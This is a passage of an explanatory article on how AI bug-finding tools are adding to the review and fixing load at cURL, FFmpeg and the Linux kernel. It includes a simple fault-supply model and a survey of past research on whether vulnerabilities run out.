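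Stenberg had been less cheerful in October, when he described a steep rise in pull requests made at least partly with AI. Their quality was "not always top notch", and many contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations. He suspected that some of them didn't understand the changes their AI agents had made. If so, they can't answer a reviewer's questions, and the maintainer has to work out alone why the code is written that way.

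cURL responded by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. A newcomer now has to finish one piece of work before submitting much more. But the limit applies to each person, so a hundred newcomers could still have 200 requests open at once.

Other projects have the same problem with less money. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, warn that AI coding tools are adding review work while many projects lack reliable funding.

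Supervising the newcomers may be worth the effort for cURL. Minor vulnerabilities are now public, so anyone can write the missing fixes or help with the advisories. Whether this saves the team time depends on how many newcomers stay long enough to need less supervision and start reviewing other people's work.

### Who should do the fixing

By default, the maintainers fix whatever bugs other people find. In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, Ulises Gascón writes that the people who triage reports, write fixes and publish releases are mostly unpaid volunteers.

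Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code for playing the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 video game. In 2025, FFmpeg's maintainers called the report "CVE slop" and asked whether trillion-dollar companies should search volunteers' code with AI without supplying fixes, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. The bug was real, so the report was not slop in Stenberg's sense, but the maintainers objected to the work it created.

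According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Big Sleep's reports came with public scrutiny and deadlines but no patches. FFmpeg was already behind when it received them. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a message to FFmpeg's developers, Michael listed 17 open vulnerabilities from Google's fuzzing service and gave the "continuous stream of security issues" as one reason version 8.0 was late.

Google regards finding flaws as a contribution in its own right, and *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* lists bug-hunting programmes among the ways the company has supported open source for more than 20 years. The flaws exist whether or not Google reports them, and a maintainer who knows about one can at least decide what to do. This is a good argument for reporting dangerous flaws, but a weaker one for reporting a fault in the opening frames of an old game, where dealing with the report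 may be more trouble than the fault would ever be.

Asking finders for a patch seems fair, but it would limit the number of reports less than it once would have, because AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write one. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 on 2,343 patching attempts, or less than $3 each, so a company that sends hundreds of reports could cheaply attach a patch to every one. If a third of those patches were wrong in ways the reproducer doesn't reveal, the maintainers would have even more to check.

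It would be more useful to require that someone who understands the flaw check the patch, explain it and stay involved until the project merges it. The finder would then contribute some of the time that the patch takes.

The maintainers would still have to review AI-written fixes. "We stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans," Stenberg wrote. He doesn't object to AI-written code in itself, since people make mistakes too, and reviews and tests catch errors from either source. But he thinks writing code is a small part of the job compared with maintaining it for decades.

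## Whether the supply of bugs will run out

More engineers and better patches help a project get through its reports faster. How long it will need that help depends on how many bugs are left to find and how quickly new ones appear.

In April Stenberg relayed a suggestion that findings from AI tools might level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing. In October he told an audience that "Eventually the wave probably slows down", but he expected the load to grow first. Two weeks later he wrote that he did not expect a decrease in the next several months.

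AI tools find faults that are already in the code, so each correct fix leaves one fewer to find. Projects also run the tools on new code, which should catch some mistakes before release. But developers keep adding features, fixes can themselves be faulty, and newer tools may find bugs that current ones miss. Stenberg didn't know whether better tools would find 10 per cent more bugs or 1,000 per cent more, or for how many years they could keep improving.

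### A simple model

Suppose a program contains *S* faults that current tools can find. Each month people find a share *p* of them, which the maintainers fix, and developers accidentally add *a* new ones. The next month starts with (1 − *p*)*S* + *a* such faults. When a better tool appears, this number jumps, because the tool can find faults that nobody could find before.

In a hypothetical program with 100 faults, people find 10 per cent of the remaining faults each month while developers add two. In the first month people find ten, which leaves 92 faults once the two new ones are counted. The table shows this program first with no better tools, and then with a new tool every six months that makes another 50 faults findable.

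| Month | Findings with no better tool | Findings with a better tool every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 13 | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 12.5 |

Without better tools, findings fall by about three quarters in two years and approach two a month, the rate at which developers add new faults. With better tools, findings drop between one tool and the next but average about ten a month in the long run. The two columns are identical up to month 6, so maintainers can't tell from half a year of falling reports which of the two patterns their project will follow.

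Searching harder finds the existing bugs sooner, but in the long run bugs will still be found at the rate that new findable ones appear. Even a temporary surge would therefore leave maintainers with a permanent flow of reports, which might be small or might still be too much for a team of volunteers.

The model counts distinct faults, so duplicate reports would come on top. It also assumes that maintainers fix everything at once, which they don't.

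### What older research found

Researchers were arguing about whether the supply of bugs would run out long before language models could read code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) recounts the security expert Dan Geer's argument that each fix makes software noticeably safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, but is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense.

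In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of bugs was shrinking. He took 1,678 vulnerabilities from a public database and checked whether people found fewer of them as a program got older. He saw no clear decline for four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

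Even when he ignored biases that exaggerated the decline, Rescorla estimated that finding half of the vulnerabilities took about two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that the supply of vulnerabilities wasn't shrinking. In that case, he argued, publishing a vulnerability does more harm than keeping quiet, because a criminal would rarely have found the same one and many users are slow to install the fix.

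That argument is weaker in 2026. Rescorla assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order, but the duplicate reports at cURL and the Linux kernel show that they often find the same ones. He did allow that some vulnerabilities might be obvious enough for several people to find, while many others remain mostly undiscovered.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, distrusted Rescorla's database because it was unreliable about when vulnerabilities had entered the code. They worked out the dates for the operating system OpenBSD from its source code. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already present in the version released at the start, in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Using a statistical model, Ozment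 and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68 per cent of the old vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about 42.

This is good evidence that a stock of old faults can shrink. But the count of 87 deliberately leaves out new faults, and the other 53 vulnerabilities came from code that developers added or changed later. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that effort matters. At Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

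Later studies reached different conclusions. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. They concluded that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2020) looked at widely used programs in the Linux distribution Debian and found no clear evidence that the vulnerability rate falls with time.

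Alexopoulos and a different group of colleagues then measured how long vulnerabilities survive. The average across 11 open-source projects was four years, with about two for the browser Chromium and seven for OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), the study itself, found that introducing fuzzers had not significantly reduced how long memory errors survived, though these are the errors fuzzers are best at finding.

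Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim to have settled Geer's question with a proof. They wrote a 622-line C program that contains 11 vulnerabilities and generates a module with five more every time it runs, without limit. Because the additional vulnerabilities come from new code, the proof shows that software can keep gaining vulnerabilities if it keeps growing. It is little help in estimating how many remain in cURL's code at any given time.

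### What cURL's records show

cURL's experience with AI scanners looks like the right-hand column of the table. Findings dwindled until three tools came up empty in late August 2026, and then AISLE's improved system and Anthropic's scanner brought in dozens each.

The autumn batches may be due to a better tool, but AISLE's full audit was probably also a more thorough search. A better tool increases the number of bugs that can be found, while a longer search with the same tool uses up the supply sooner.

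In *Approaching zero bugs?*, published on 30 April, Stenberg proposed two ways to tell whether the supply of bugs is running low. The first is how old vulnerabilities are when people report them. If tools can find nearly every bug, soon only recent ones should be left.

Stenberg wrote in *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) that, as of December 2024 and after 161 CVEs, the median vulnerability had been in cURL for 2,583 days, or about seven years. In his weekly email of 8 May 2026, the median was still seven years and the average was eight.

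These figures cover every CVE in cURL's history, so new ones change them slowly. If the first 161 had averaged eight years and the 27 published between then and May 2026 had all been brand-new mistakes, the overall average would still have been 6.9 years. The median age of each year's new CVEs would be a quicker test, though it might rise before it fell, because people clearing a backlog of undiscovered bugs find many old ones.

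Stenberg's second test is the number of bug fixes, which should drop once few bugs are left. His release notes list 282 fixes in the 49 days before the April release, or 5.8 a day. The rate then fell for two releases, to 4.7 a day for the June release and 4.3 for the one in September, a period that included the July break. In November Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks, about nine a day. Part of this rise may be due to the new contributors, since more people can fix more bugs.

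In April Stenberg concluded that cURL was not close to zero bugs. Neither test gives a reason to change that answer.

After each cURL release, researchers and their AI models also look for mistakes similar to the ones just fixed. Stenberg hasn't published how many further findings each fix leads to, but if the average were 0.3, each original finding would eventually lead to a total of about 1.4, including itself. The chain could keep going only if each fix led to at least one more finding on average, and only until the similar mistakes ran out.

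Stenberg has another reason to expect many more bugs. He wrote in October that people can combine libcurl's options in an "almost infinite" number of ways. According to the release notes, libcurl had 312 options for a transfer in September. That makes 48,516 possible pairs and about five million sets of three, without varying the order or the protocol. Most combinations are harmless, and many of the rest would never occur in practice. The number of remaining vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on how far-fetched a case the team will count as a vulnerability.

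The team can also reduce the number of remaining bugs by deleting code. cURL removed support for the streaming protocol RTMP in April and for TLS-SRP, a way of logging in with a password over an encrypted connection, in September. It plans to drop two older technologies, NTLM and SMB. Rewriting cURL in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, would help less than many people expect. Stenberg estimates that a Rust version would still have had 67 of the 81 vulnerabilities the team had confirmed in 2026 by November.

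### What the Linux kernel's records show

The kernel has enough fixes for a proper statistical test. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) used Claude models to analyse the kernel's history and estimate how often code of a given age needs fixing. The rates hardly changed from 2019 to 2025, though an automatic fuzzer had been testing the kernel since 2015. If this is what levelling off after fuzzing looks like, fixes continue at a steady rate for years.

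In the first quarter of 2026, code more than six months old received 1.5 times as many fixes as normal for its age. This rose to 2.5 times in the second quarter and 3.9 times in the third. Beale estimates that the real increase was about threefold, because developers had also become better at recording which change introduced the bug being fixed. The median age of fixed vulnerabilities rose from between 3.1 and 3.4 years in 2022–25 to 4.9 years in 2026.

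Developers are evidently working through old faults, and the pace was still increasing up to September. Beale looked for a trend that could be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities in the kernel, but found the data didn't yet allow even a rough figure.

From May to September 2026, kernel fixes less than a month old needed correcting about half as often as in 2025, while the rate for fixes between one and six months old barely changed. If the drop means that AI reviewers now catch mistakes before developers merge them, fewer new bugs are entering the code, which would be the best sign yet that the surge in reports is temporary. But developers busy with old bugs may not have dealt with the new ones yet.

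Faulty fixes add only modestly to the supply of bugs. A hundred kernel fixes from 2018 to 2023 led to about eight follow-up fixes within three years. In Beale's model, if the faster pace of 2026 continued, a hundred fixes would lead to about 17 follow-ups within five years, nearly twice the historical figure. Total repair work would be about two and a half times what it used to be, mostly because people are finding old bugs faster.

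Beale counts completed fixes, not incoming reports. If the number of fixes levels off in 2027, that could mean the bugs are running out or the maintainers can't work any faster.

### How to tell the forecasts apart

The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that the load will last well into 2027. It is little help in predicting what happens after that, because the tools have been good for less than a year and are still improving. The number of reports alone is a poor guide to how many bugs are left, since it also falls when a project closes its inbox or researchers turn to other software. The following observations would be more informative.

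| Observation | If the wave is passing | If the load will last |
|---|---|---|
| Age of each year's new vulnerabilities | Drops to months once people have cleared the old faults | Stays at several years |
| First scan with each better tool | Finds fewer faults than the previous tool's first scan | Finds as many or more |
| Faults in code written since AI review began | Much rarer than in older code | About as common |
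| Separate researchers using different tools | Mostly find the same faults | Mostly find different ones |
| Reports waiting for a fix | Decline along with new reports | Keep growing, even if the number of fixes levels off |

Duplicate reports can make the supply of bugs look smaller than it is, because people who use the same popular model may find the same bugs and miss many others. A fairer test would be to search the same version of the code with two unrelated tools before anyone fixes anything. If each tool found 20 bugs and ten were the same, a rough estimate of the total would be 40. If only one were the same, the estimate would be 400.

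cURL already records the age of every vulnerability, so Stenberg could publish the yearly figures at any time. For the kernel, Beale expects another six to nine months of data, which would run to the summer of 2027, to give a clearer picture of the trend.
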